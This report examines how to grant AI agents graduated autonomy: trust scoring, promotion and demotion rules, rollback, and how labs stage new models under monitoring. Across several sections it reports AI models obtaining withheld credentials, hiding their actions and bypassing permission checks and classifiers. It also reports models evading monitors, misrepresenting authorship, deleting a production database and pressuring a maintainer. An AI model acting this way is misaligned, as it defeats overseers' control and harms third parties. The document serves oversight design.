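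In the API data, 80% of tool calls came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, and 73% seemed to have a person involved in some way. Claude sometimes labeled calls as having human involvement when they had none, so Anthropic treats the estimates as upper limits. People were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones.

Only 0.8% of actions seemed irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The share of tasks that include an irreversible action could be very different. If an agent makes 100 tool calls on every job and only the last is irreversible, its rate per action is 1%. Nearly half the calls came from software engineering, where a single job can involve many file edits. The shop's agent might make five calls for each complaint and end with a payment, so its rate would be 20%.

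### Later studies of use

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a later independent study, found a different pattern in almost 18,000 sessions from developers who publish their code and agreed to publish their agent logs. Users interrupted Claude Code in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code it wrote. They pushed back after about 46% of prompts, usually by correcting the agent or reporting a failure after it finished. An owner who counted only interruptions would therefore miss most of the disagreement.

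In one study, Claude Code stopped to ask a question in about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted it. Anthropic had found that it stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. The two groups of users differ, and the researchers may have counted questions differently. The logs also come from early adopters and omit sessions in which the user abandoned the agent's work entirely. Because the studies disagree this much about the same product, neither is a good source for an owner's target.

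*SWE-chat* also shows how acceptance can rise while quality falls. Users kept 65.0% of the agent's lines when it wrote nearly all the code that went into a project, compared with 55.9% when people and agents wrote the code together. Baumann and colleagues point out that the higher figure could reflect better output or less scrutiny. An automated scanner found 0.47 new security weaknesses per 1,000 lines in the code written almost entirely by agents and 0.15 in the jointly written code. The projects may have differed in other ways, but a gate based on acceptance rates would have favored the group with about three times as many new weaknesses per line.

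A fall in complaints is just as hard to interpret. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 sessions and found that misalignment became less common over time. The study counted a problem only if the user objected to it in the conversation, so it missed cases where someone silently deleted the agent's work. Some of the decline could therefore come from users who had stopped complaining. Among the problems counted, violations of instructions and false reports of progress made up a growing share.

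### Can models handle more autonomy than they get?

Anthropic argues that there is a "deployment overhang": models can handle more autonomy than people give them. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest turns in Claude Code (the top 0.1%) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The increase didn't jump when new models came out, so better models can't be the whole explanation. Anthropic also cites its employees' results and an estimate by METR, which measures AI systems' abilities, that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours.

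None of this establishes the claim. Longer turns don't show that people were right to let the agent run for longer, since growing over-reliance could produce the same smooth curve. Running time is also a poor measure of independent work. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* describes an agent that ran for more than three hours because it was waiting for an automated build-and-test process to finish.

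METR's five hours is how long the task would take a person, while the 45 minutes is how long the agent ran, so the gap between them is not spare capacity. Anthropic says the two figures are not directly comparable. METR's estimate also comes from tests without real-world consequences and is for a 50% success rate, which would probably be too low for a shop to let an agent pay refunds.

People have since handed over longer tasks, as Anthropic's argument would predict. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that by May 2026, 25.6% of sampled individual Codex users had made at least one request that would take a person more than eight hours. The figure doesn't measure how well the work turned out. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that Microsoft's chief executive and OpenAI make similar arguments about unused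 ability. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft all profit when customers use agents more.

How much autonomy an agent can handle also depends on who is directing it. In Anthropic's follow-up, 15% of novices' sessions had firm evidence of success, such as passing tests, compared with 28% to 33% for users with at least intermediate knowledge of the task. An overhang may well exist for knowledgeable users doing work they can test and undo. The February study offers much less support for giving agents wider authority, because so few of the actions in it were irreversible.

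### Trust at the gate

High trust should not qualify an agent for more authority. If the shop promotes its agent whenever the approval rate reaches 98%, clerks who approve actions because they are tired will hasten the promotion, which will then remove the checks they were still making. Developers don't seem to make up for lost checks with other safeguards. Wu and colleagues compared autonomy in different activities with approval of different types of action. In 48 of 77 comparisons, developers who gave agents more autonomy also approved more actions without close review, and they did not use more safeguards.

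Low trust is a good reason to keep a gate closed until the owner knows the cause. The clerks may have noticed something the tests don't cover, such as replies that are correct but insulting. If an audit shows that the proposals they reject are mostly right, the problem is under-reliance, and the owner could show the clerks the agent's measured error rates for each kind of claim. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that researchers test whether such figures calibrate people's trust better than the agent's own statements of confidence.

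Approvals are most useful for checking the supervisors. Suppose the agent makes 600 proposals a month and 1% are wrong. The clerks see only about six errors, too few to show what share they usually catch. The shop could add 30 proposals that it knows are wrong, with the payments disabled, and leave them out of the approval rate. If the clerks catch 27, their approval is some evidence that a proposal is right. If they catch 10, the shop should fix the review, perhaps by giving each clerk fewer proposals, before raising any limit that depends on it.

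## Rules for promotion, demotion and rollback

The shop now has error rates, counts of violations and some idea of how closely its clerks read. It still has to decide which results should raise the agent's refund limit and which should lower it again. The design that AWS published in 2026 is a useful example because it gives numbers for most of these decisions. However, it is a template for AWS's own products, and AWS reports no results from using it.

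### A template with four stages

The system scores each agent from 0 to 100 over its last 50 actions. The score is a weighted average of five dimensions.

| Dimension | Weight | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 25% | Whether the agent completes tasks correctly |
| Safety | 20% | Whether it respects boundaries and keeps to permitted tools |
| Consistency | 20% | Whether its pattern of tool use stays the same |
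| Compliance | 20% | Whether it reasons before acting and follows its guardrails |
| Efficiency | 15% | Whether it avoids needless retries and waste |

The score determines the agent's stage, which AWS calls a tier.

| Stage | Score range | Score needed to enter | Permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probation | 0–40 | None | Read and list only |
| Supervised | 41–70 | 46 | Also write, with a person approving high-risk actions |
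| Trusted | 71–90 | 76 | Execute and modify, with anomalies flagged for review |
| Autonomous | 91–100 | 96 | Full access, with audits afterward |

Every new agent starts on probation, however well it did in tests. To move up, it has to keep its score more than five points above the bottom of the new stage's range for a whole 50-action window. It is demoted immediately if its score drops out of its current range, if safety falls below a separate minimum, or if the system detects an attempt to plant instructions in its work. Software outside the agent enforces these rules by blocking the tools that the current stage doesn't allow.

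A window of fifty actions can cover very little work. AWS scores every tool call, so if the shop's agent makes five calls per complaint, the window covers ten complaints, or half a day's work at 20 complaints a day. Fifty successful refunds were already weak evidence, and fifty successful tool calls are weaker because they come from only ten complaints.

Immediate demotion can also penalize an agent that did nothing wrong. AWS looks for known injection phrases, and a single match blocks the call and counts against the agent. A customer who pasted such a phrase into a complaint might get the agent demoted even if the agent ignored it. The shop would do better to send the complaint to a clerk and demote the agent only if it tried to obey the phrase.

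Any change to the agent's prompt, configuration or tools must pass a separate automated test before release. The test runs the new version on cases with known answers, including attempts to hijack the agent or steal data. One unauthorized tool call in any hostile case blocks the release. How strict this rule is depends on the number of hostile cases, and AWS doesn't suggest a number. An agent that succumbs to 2% of attacks has a 67% chance of passing a test with 20 different ones. If the team reruns the test after a failure without changing the agent, the chance of passing at least once in two runs is 89%.

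### The gap between the thresholds

With a single threshold at 91, an agent whose score varied between 90 and 92 would keep gaining and losing full access, and the clerks would be unsure which refunds to check. The remedy, which engineers call hysteresis, is to require a higher score to gain access than to keep it. If the thresholds are 96 and 91, an agent promoted at 96 has to lose five points before it is demoted.

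Five points is a sensible gap for this score. If each dimension is a simple average over the window, one wrong answer lowers accuracy by two points and the composite by half a point, so an agent must give about ten extra wrong answers to cross the gap. For an agent that usually gets 90% of its tasks right, chance alone typically moves the composite by only about one point.

The drawback is that an agent's stage depends partly on its history. If two agents score 94 today, one may have full access because it once scored 96, while the other remains at a lower stage.

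Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, simulated a rule that promoted agents slowly and demoted them quickly. Agents moved up after their score exceeded a threshold plus a margin in three consecutive readings, and moved down at once if it fell by more than 0.10, on a scale of 0 to 1, in a single interval. In the 20 intervals after a sudden collapse in performance, agents held more authority than their score justified for an average of 0.8 intervals, compared with about 10 under a rule that was equally slow in both directions.

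When the same decline was spread over 5 to 20 intervals, the fast rule almost never fired, and agents kept excess authority for 15.9 to 18.9 of the 20 intervals. The rule responded to how quickly the score fell and ignored how low it had gone. The scores were artificial and did not come from a real agent, but the flaw follows from the rule itself. AWS avoids this flaw by demoting agents at a fixed level as well as after particular events. Shihab and colleagues propose the same combination but did not test it. The blog tianpan.co (2026) adds a softer trigger for slow declines, which queues an agent for human review within 24 hours if staff gradually overrule it more often.

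### What the average hides

A weighted average lets strength on one dimension make up for weakness on another. The agents below score 100 on everything not mentioned.

| Agent | Composite | Result if only the composite counted |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy 80 | 95 | Keeps full access, but could not newly enter that stage |
| Safety 70 | 94 | Keeps full access, but could not newly enter that stage |
| Safety 50 | 90 | Qualifies for the Trusted stage |
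| Safety 0 | 80 | Qualifies for the Trusted stage |

The agent with a safety score of 70 could be one whose proposals staff reject 30% of the time. AWS uses the rejection rate to cap the safety score, so a 30% rejection rate caps it at 70. But safety makes up only a fifth of the overall score, so the cap lowers the agent's total by just six points.

AWS therefore adds a safety floor, a minimum safety score that good scores elsewhere can't offset. It doesn't give a value for the floor, and a low one may have no effect. An agent with a safety score below 55 can't reach a composite of 91 even with perfect scores on the other four dimensions, so it would lose full access even without a floor. A floor of 50 would therefore change nothing at the top stage. To stop an agent from entering that stage when its composite qualifies, the floor has to be above 80. At the Trusted stage, any floor above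 zero matters, because the composite alone would admit an agent with a safety score of zero.

The floor also has to block promotion, although AWS describes it only as a trigger for demotion. Suppose the floor is 60 and an agent with a safety score of 50 drops from Trusted to Supervised. Its composite score is still 90, above the 76 it needs to return, so after another 50 actions it would return to Trusted and immediately drop again.

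Microsoft's open-source toolkit for controlling agents, described in *Agent Governance Toolkit* (mosiddi, 2026), restricts an agent when more than 1% of its actions violate policy, whatever its overall trust score. One violation of any kind in 50 actions would exceed that limit, yet an agent could make ten payments to thieves in 1,000 actions and stay within it if it committed no other violations. A percentage limit works for minor violations, but the shop should demote the agent after a single serious one.

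Staff rejections are an unreliable input to a safety score, because a clerk who approves proposals without reading them rejects none, which raises the cap to 100. At the top stage, where people only audit afterward, there are no proposals to reject. The shop would instead have to count the refunds its auditors reverse.

A safety floor doesn't help with accuracy either. An agent that began getting one refund in five wrong would still score 95 and keep full access. The Cloud Security Alliance's *The Agentic Trust Framework* (2026) avoids this problem by requiring an agent to pass five separate gates: performance, security testing, business value, incident record and sign-off. To reach the highest level, an agent needs more than 99% accuracy and eight weeks at the level below with no critical incidents.

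Separate gates reject more good agents. An agent with a 90% chance of passing each of five independent gates has only a 59% chance of passing them all. Gates can also rely on poor measures. This framework requires staff to accept more than 95% of an agent's recommendations before the agent may act alone, but staff who approve recommendations without paying attention will easily reach that rate.

### Easy tasks and separate scores

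The AWS score covers everything the agent does. Suppose 48 of an agent's last 50 actions were order look-ups, all correct, and the other two were refunds, both wrong. Its accuracy is 96, and with full marks on the other measures its composite score is 99, so it would qualify for full access despite getting every refund wrong. The problem is more extreme during probation, when an agent may only read and list, because it earns write permission without having performed any writes.

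Nomotic's *Dynamic Trust*, a vendor's documentation, defines "trust farming" as performing many low-risk actions quickly to build trust for one high-risk action. Nomotic's defense is to have one violation lower trust by as much as five successes raise it. This isn't enough, because an agent that broke a rule in one action out of ten would still gain trust, since its nine successes would outweigh the violation. The penalty also doesn't apply while an agent farms trust by looking up orders, which breaks no rules. An agent can even farm trust unintentionally, for example by passing every difficult claim to a clerk and so having an excellent record on the rest.

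The obvious remedy is to score each type of action separately. *Earned Autonomy*, a support agent that a developer built for a Google hackathon, has separate scores for refunds, plan changes and cancellations, so good work on refunds doesn't count toward cancellations. Refunds and plan changes start as proposals that a person reviews, while cancellations start blocked because a wrongful one is hard to undo.

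Its thresholds for promotion are much too easy to meet. Full autonomy requires a 95% pass rate over at least 12 samples, but a language model grades each conversation on three points, so four conversations supply the 12 samples. An agent that mishandles one refund in five has a 41% chance of handling four in a row correctly. But any single failure leads to demotion, so an agent that fails on only 1% of refunds would lose its autonomy every 100 refunds on average, or every five days at the shop.

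Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, also give each skill its own level. They promote a skill when people correct its output less than a set share of the time and less often than they did three review periods earlier. Taken literally, the second condition would hold back an agent that needed no corrections from the start, since its correction rate couldn't fall below zero. Weber and Taneja also recommend planting errors to check that reviewers are still paying attention.

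Scoring each type of action separately requires more evidence. If one customer a week asks to close an account, the agent needs almost a year to handle 50 closures. Some actions will never have enough of a record. Among these, *The Agentic Company OS* (2026) keeps the sensitive ones, such as refunds above a threshold, behind a gate regardless of how well the agent does elsewhere. AWS similarly advises in its technical guidance that standing approvals should cover a specific command or resource, never all future operations of a type. That advice is hard to reconcile with a top stage that offers "full access".

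Demotion can be broader than promotion. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026), a design for network operations, demotes an agent only in the category where its failures accumulate. That works if the shop's agent misreads the returns policy. But if the agent opens the wrong customer's record, the same fault could affect every action that starts with opening a record, and the shop should restrict all of those actions until it knows the cause.

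Even a separate score can measure the wrong thing. *Earned Autonomy*, a set of principles from the vendor NeuBird for agents that repair live computer systems, requires an agent to find the cause of faults with over 94% accuracy before it may start fixing them. But an agent can diagnose a fault correctly and then restart the wrong machine. NeuBird also includes limits on the damage and automatic reversal, and these have to protect against bad repairs because the accuracy figure measures only diagnosis.

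### Who approves a promotion

In AWS's description, the system lifts the restriction once the score has stayed high enough, and AWS mentions no human decision at that point. Weber and Taneja require a person to authorize every promotion but let the system demote automatically. Their arrangement is better because a mistaken demotion wastes some staff time, while a mistaken promotion can do much more harm and may go unnoticed.

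The Cloud Security Alliance asks for more approvals as an agent's authority grows. The technical owner and the business owner approve every promotion, the security team joins them before an agent may act alone, and a risk committee also approves the highest level. In a small shop, the owner may fill all these roles, and also saves on wages when the agent is promoted. The clerks know the agent's habits from reading its proposals, but they may worry about their jobs. It makes sense for the owner to decide only after hearing from a clerk and someone with no stake in the result.

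An approver who looks only at an agent's score adds little to the promotion decision. *Shadow to Autopilot*, on tianpan.co, describes an unnamed financial company whose agent suggested which transactions to approve. The agent had done well in a week of tests and its approval rates looked good. Three weeks later, staff found that it was wrongly holding back transactions from users who didn't speak English. Nobody had checked the results separately for different groups of users. The blog recommends keeping a written record of each promotion that states its scope, the results that justified it, the conditions for reversing it and who may reverse it.

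The agent should have no part in deciding its own stage. *The Agentic Company OS* stores trust levels where an agent can read but not change them.

### Borrowing another agent's authority

An agent on a low stage could get around its limits by asking a more trusted agent to act for it. AWS prevents this by applying the rules of the lowest stage held by any agent in the chain. If a Supervised refund agent asks an Autonomous accounting agent to pay $300, the Supervised rules apply, and a person must approve the payment as a high-risk action. Microsoft's toolkit similarly lets an agent delegate only permissions narrower than its own.

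Both rules depend on knowing who started the chain. If the refund agent emails its request to the accounting agent, the system may treat the email as the start of a new chain. Stages earned in different jobs are also hard to compare, since an accounting agent may have become Autonomous by sorting invoices. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) adds that an agent may be good at its own task without knowing enough to judge whether another agent is capable or trustworthy. GPT-6 Astra set up its hourly helper with approvals switched off, which is a reason to make choosing a helper a separate permission.

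### When old evidence stops counting

AWS's release gate runs only after changes to the prompt, the configuration or the tools, so a supplier can update the agent's model without triggering it. The rolling window makes this worse, because ten actions after an update, 40 of the 50 results behind the agent's score still come from the old model.

The hackathon agent's builder showed the danger of changing models by swapping in a weaker one with the same prompt and tools. The stronger model had resisted four rounds of increasingly manipulative customers, but the weaker one broke policy on a confusing ticket about a double charge. The tests caught the error, the system demoted the agent, and the ticket became a permanent test case.

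How much of an agent's record to keep after an update is a matter of judgment. According to the website Agentic Trust, the Cloud Security Alliance's framework discards the whole record when the underlying model changes. The agent then needs at least 14 weeks to return to the top stage, so if the supplier replaced the model every four months, it would spend about three weeks of every 17 there. That schedule might lead an owner to put off updates that fix real faults. *Soei* (2026), a design for coding agents, is less strict. It reruns old tasks after an upgrade and demotes the agent if a measurement crosses its limit. The shop could combine the two approaches by clearing the window, replaying last month's complaints and starting the new model one stage lower.

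Prompt changes need similar care. AWS's *AGENTOPS02-BP03 Implement agent behavior versioning and rollback capabilities* warns against treating them as low-risk just because no code has changed. It recommends sending a new version 5–10% of traffic at first. That gives a large company plenty of evidence, but the shop would see only one or two complaints a day. This is enough to notice that an agent has stopped working, but not that it has become slightly worse.

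Some designs also give evidence less weight as it ages. In Microsoft's toolkit, an agent's trust score falls if the agent goes without positive results, and Schachter's blog post *Earned Autonomy* gives recent results more weight in each category of task. This helps when conditions change gradually, for instance as fraudsters learn new tricks, but it does not replace starting afresh after an update.

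### Watching, stopping and restoring

After promotion, AWS adds a small share of planted cases to live traffic. It checks whether the agent called the expected tools in the expected order and avoided forbidden ones, which is easier to verify than the wording of a reply. AWS keeps the results out of the agent's ordinary performance figures. Detection can be slow at low volume. If the shop planted one case a day and the agent began to fail a fifth of all cases, it would take five days on average for the agent to fail a planted case. By then it would have mishandled about 20 real complaints. The shop still needs to check samples of real work, as OpenAI does after its releases.

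When safety drops below the floor, AWS's system alerts the operators, narrows the agent's permissions and restores the last stable version. Operators also have an emergency stop, a single rule that denies every tool call, usually within seconds. The Cloud Security Alliance asks for a stop to take effect in less than one second. Both times are short compared with how long a person takes to notice that something is wrong. The stop can't recall a payment that has already gone out, and it may interrupt a job halfway, such as after the agent cancels an order but before it refunds the customer, so somebody has to go through the unfinished jobs.

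In the AWS template, any version that passes the release gate becomes the last stable one, so the system might restore a version that went live an hour before the trouble began. Under AWS's stricter rollback guidance, teams should restore a version they have deliberately marked as known to be good, finish the rollback within five minutes and rehearse it every quarter.

Restoring an earlier version won't help if something else caused the problem, such as a new kind of fraud or the supplier withdrawing a model. It may also leave the agent's stored memory unchanged. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information between tasks, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works.

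### Undoing what the agent did

Restoring an earlier version of the agent doesn't reverse refunds the newer version has already issued. To reverse them, the shop needs a record of each action and a way to undo it. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes a system that logs actions and undoes the most recent first, because later steps often depend on earlier ones. Ordinary software does this, so recovery doesn't rely on the agent that made the mistake.

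Reversing an action can destroy other people's work. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) had an agent edit a file, let someone else edit it, and then restored the copy saved before the agent's change. The restoration erased the later edit in all eight tests. A method that compared the versions kept the later edit when it was in a different paragraph, and left the conflict for a person when both edits were on the same line. Similarly, if the shop restored last night's order database to remove one bad refund, it would lose every order placed this morning.

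Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes and suggest how much autonomy suits each. The shop examples here are illustrations.

| Class | Example at the shop | Suggested autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Looking up an order | Act alone |
| Restorable | Editing a private note, with the old text saved | Act, then notify someone |
| Compensable | Reserving stock that the shop can release for a small known cost | Ask first, or use an approved budget |
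| Hard to recover | Changing who can access an account | Ask every time |
| Irreversible | Sending a customer's address to a stranger | Never act alone |

The classes are useful for finding actions that need a gate, but they don't measure harm. Waghmare and Sufi count any message deliberately sent to an outsider as irreversible, so under the suggested policy the shop's agent could never tell a customer that a parcel was on its way. They say that reversibility doesn't replace judging severity. Nobody can unsend a routine reply, but a mistake in one rarely does much damage, so the shop can let the agent send routine replies alone.

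Many so-called reversals try to compensate for an action rather than undo it. In an example from Microsoft's toolkit, an agent drafts an email, sends it and updates a customer record. If the update fails, the software runs compensating actions in reverse order. It can delete the draft, but it can only try to limit the damage from the sent email. The same is true of disclosed files or money paid to a fraudster. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) therefore requires explicit authorization in advance for any action that has no compensating step.

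A delay before an action takes effect is often more useful than a way to reverse it. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab) reports that the agent found an access token on the user's machine that opened the whole account at Railway, the database's host. The agent then called Railway's programming interface directly, so a gate on its approved tools would not have intercepted the call. Deletions through Railway's website could be canceled for 48 hours, but those through the programming interface took effect at once.

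Railway recovered the data and has since added the 48-hour delay to the interface. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that PocketOS still had a 30-hour outage, which recovering the data could not undo. The shop could add similar delays by suspending an account for two days before deleting it, and by holding each large refund until the evening so that a clerk has time to cancel it.

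## How AI laboratories stage new models

The shop's agent runs on a model that another company built. Before the shop decides anything about refunds, that company has already decided who may use the model and for what, starting with its own staff. Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, often before public release. It is usually the first time the model does real work.

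The stakes can be higher at this stage than at later ones. A coding agent at an AI laboratory may work close to unreleased models, security keys and the software that trains its successors. The laboratory has to decide whether to allow this before anyone has used the model in daily work.

### Anthropic's 24-hour check

Anthropic used to let its staff work with a new version of a model as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. It added a step for Claude Mythos Preview, whose abilities had grown unusually fast. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model describes a 24-hour window in which only a small group of testers had access to the first usable version, and the company kept it out of Claude Code and its other internal agent tools. Anthropic wanted to reduce the risk that a misaligned model would act against the company from inside its systems.

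Specialists in alignment, security and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) ran about a dozen assessments at once. An automated audit tested the model in many invented situations, and the team repeated the audit while suppressing the model's internal signs of suspecting a test. The team also replayed a week of real coding requests from staff and reviewed the model's recent behavior in training.

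The team also tested whether the model could evade safeguards, whether it was deliberately underperforming on tests of dangerous abilities, and how much it could work out without writing down its reasoning. Security specialists tried to get it to steal its own weights or Anthropic's most important cryptographic keys. The team then combined its findings into one recommendation, which the company's research leaders reviewed before they lifted the block.

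The team recommended going ahead. It had found no sign of coherent misaligned goals, and the model refused to help steal weights or keys even under pressure. But the model was better than its predecessor at completing a secret side task without a monitor noticing, and it sometimes claimed to have carried out steps it had not. Staff got access on February 24, 2026.

The most worrying behavior appeared only after that. Early versions obtained credentials that Anthropic had deliberately withheld, published internal technical material against a user's wishes, and in a few cases tried to hide what they had done. When a researcher asked one version to stop a single evaluation, it stopped everyone's similar evaluations, despite warnings to be careful. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all from early versions, and changed the model's training in response. It admits it did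 not know how much risk those versions posed when it first let staff use them.

Anthropic gives several reasons why the check missed this. Its automated audit could not imitate very long working sessions well, a small group of testers could not reproduce the variety of a whole company's work, and the short window encouraged everyone to look for blatant failures.

Some of the behavior was also too rare to find in a day. Anthropic's monitoring found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million Claude Code transcripts. At that rate, a test with 100,000 transcripts would have less than a 10% chance of including one, and a test would need about three million to have a 95% chance. A longer check might well have caught the more common kinds of recklessness, but probably not the cover-ups.

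The other difficulty is that, on tests of its inclinations alone, every version of Mythos Preview seemed to pose less risk than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributes the added danger to the model's greater abilities and the new uses they made possible. An owner could similarly underestimate a new agent's risk at any gate. If the agent makes half as many serious errors as its predecessor, but people trust it with work where each error does five times as much damage, the expected damage is two and a half times as high.

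Anthropic said it would repeat its check before internal use for future models. It has said little about whether it lengthened the check. Neither Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from June, nor its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from September, has a separate section on such a check, though the company may still have run it.

The two cards do include problems from live work. In June, Anthropic listed a case in which Mythos 5 tried to pass its code off as a human's to avoid a second review. In September, it reported that Mythos 5.1 had sometimes worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, and very rarely had started helper agents with permission checks turned off. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. Even at that rate, a company whose agents produced a million completions a day could see up to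 100 cases daily.

If live monitoring finds what the check misses, gaps in that monitoring matter a great deal. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's report, the monitoring still did not cover all employees or all work on sensitive computing clusters. Anthropic could not confirm its own account of one incident involving a permission bypass because it had no monitoring record.

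The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a setting meant for internal use turned off both the filters and the logging, so Anthropic had to go back to the raw transcripts to find out what people had asked. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on August 31, says that the company had since extended monitoring to most other internal use of its advanced agents and was building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

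Some models may never move beyond internal use. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 will stay inside the company. Rules that apply only at public release would not cover such a model, so it would have to pass only the company's internal checks.

### When a test does the damage

Before widening access to a model, laboratories test how well it can hack, usually with its safeguards off to measure its full ability. A break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, happened during one such test at OpenAI in July 2026. OpenAI learned of it a week later, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features*. GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated took part.

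Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models to respond to an attack on the company, but the models refused to help because of safeguards meant to stop attackers. It turned to an open Chinese model instead.

OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks while it improved the isolation of its systems and expanded monitoring. It then restarted smaller projects under stricter controls. One large training run did not resume until August 28, and some small experimental runs were still on hold in September. OpenAI believes that the safeguards in its public products would have prevented the attack. Those safeguards were off for the test, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*.

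Anthropic's four incidents also had real victims, because exercises that were supposed to be simulated were connected to the internet. One model downloaded a company's user data in bulk and deleted records, and another got into a security company's database. According to Reuters, Anthropic paused hacking tests of its unreleased models by outside parties for several weeks and briefly halted its own.

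Anthropic says its pre-release audits gave no indication of misalignment this severe. It has since added tests based on the incidents and set requirements for outside organizations that test models without safeguards. When it checked whether its current monitors would have caught the incidents, its live blocking monitors caught such behavior reliably. A newer kind of monitor, which reviews the model's reasoning afterward, would have missed the worst case because the reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated.

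AISI's pause in its riskiest tests also followed misconduct by a model. In July, during a test that AISI had deliberately connected to the internet, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI reported that no harm resulted.

A hacking test is itself a stage of deployment, and a risky one, because the model is at its least restricted, the task rewards breaking in, and the testers may believe that nothing outside the test can be affected. It makes sense to require the same safeguards that an owner would require for live work, including limits enforced outside the model and someone able to stop the test.

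### GPT-6 Astra from delay to release

OpenAI applied some of these lessons to its next model. In August 2026, it told Axios that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra and would slow development until it had suitable safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reports that the company also paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements.

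"Critical" is a level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. A model reaches this level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. The framework requires safeguards at this level during development as well as before release. OpenAI was right to slow down while it was still unsure whether a model had reached it, because a laboratory that waited for proof would be running the model without those safeguards in the meantime.

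On September 1, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the threshold. By then it had restricted internal use by encrypting saved copies of the model, tightening access to them, and monitoring all work in which Astra used tools, with alerts to people who could stop it. It also introduced blocking alignment evaluations, which a model must pass before staff can use it. Astra then went through a period of restricted use before becoming more widely available inside the company as a coding agent.

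OpenAI's account of this internal stage does not give the length of the restricted period or the scores that would have kept Astra out, so outsiders cannot tell how strict the requirements were. Anthropic was more open about its 24-hour period, including the fact that it failed. Still, OpenAI's design has an advantage because it puts a limited period of real work between the tests and general use, and real work exposed the worst problems with Mythos Preview.

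OpenAI followed with Astra's general release on September 3 but held back the model's most advanced hacking abilities. Forlini reports that a small group of "alpha testers", including the US government and organizations that protect critical infrastructure, had full access. OpenAI planned to watch how the model performed for them and then admit more defenders through a program called Daybreak Blue.

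Axios describes the August announcement as possibly the first time a leading laboratory had committed to slowing one of its own models over hacking concerns. The delay lasted a matter of weeks, which shows that a laboratory can hold a model back for that long in a competitive market. It is weaker evidence of what the laboratory would do if the safeguards needed another year.

### A monitor that can stop the work

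Astra's public release came with a new safeguard, based on the one OpenAI uses for its staff. A separate system checks Astra's reasoning, its actions and the rest of the conversation for signs that the agent is going beyond what the user asked, such as moving sensitive data without permission or deleting things. If it detects something that could be severe, it can pause or end the task. In ChatGPT and Codex, the user may then be able to review what happened and let the agent continue with the monitor still running, but tasks that run through the API stop.

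The monitor covers all of Astra's tool use in external deployments, at what OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls a "significant compute cost". OpenAI also warned that its safeguards would sometimes slow, pause or stop legitimate tasks, including long ones and ones with no obvious connection to security, but did not say how often.

Even an accurate monitor would produce many false alarms, because serious misconduct is rare. Suppose one task in 1,600 involves serious misconduct, the rate at which OpenAI's replay flagged Astra. If a monitor catches 80% of these cases and wrongly stops 0.5% of other tasks, then out of 100,000 tasks it would rightly stop about 50 and wrongly stop about 500, so only about one stoppage in 11 would be justified.

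False alarms would be more likely to interrupt longer tasks. If each hour had a 1% chance of a false alarm, a ten-hour task would have almost a 10% chance of being interrupted.

If the shop's agent ran on Astra through the API, a stoppage could leave staff with half-finished jobs to sort out, as the shop's own emergency stop could.

The monitor has gaps, too. It runs alongside the agent without making it wait, and OpenAI acknowledges that harm can happen before the monitor intervenes. A refund takes only a moment, so the monitor might flag a wrong one after the money has gone. For some API requests, the system can send an alert but cannot link the requests into one conversation or pause it. The shop should keep the limit in its payment service whatever the model's developer is monitoring.

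The bigger worry is that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI tested how well each model could follow instructions about its written reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. In medium-length samples, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, up from 16.1% for Sol. When told to sabotage a task and hide it, Astra could sometimes get past OpenAI's internal monitors.

In these tests, OpenAI instructed the model to evade detection, and monitors that had access to its actions did much better than those that had access only to its reasoning. The system that monitors customers' tasks checks both. But the trend matters for the next model, because a laboratory that relies on live monitoring to catch what its tests miss needs that monitoring to keep working.

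### Choosing the users

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, each model larger than the last. Laboratories now tend to give different users different versions of one model, or the same version with different restrictions.

Anthropic did this first with Mythos Preview. In April 2026, it decided against a public release because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Instead, it set up Project Glasswing, which gave the model to organizations that maintain important software so that they could find flaws before attackers did. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) puts the first group at roughly 50 partners.

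In June, Anthropic announced about 150 more organizations, in over 15 countries and in industries such as power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. Anthropic chose them largely by how much harm an attack could cause, estimating that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

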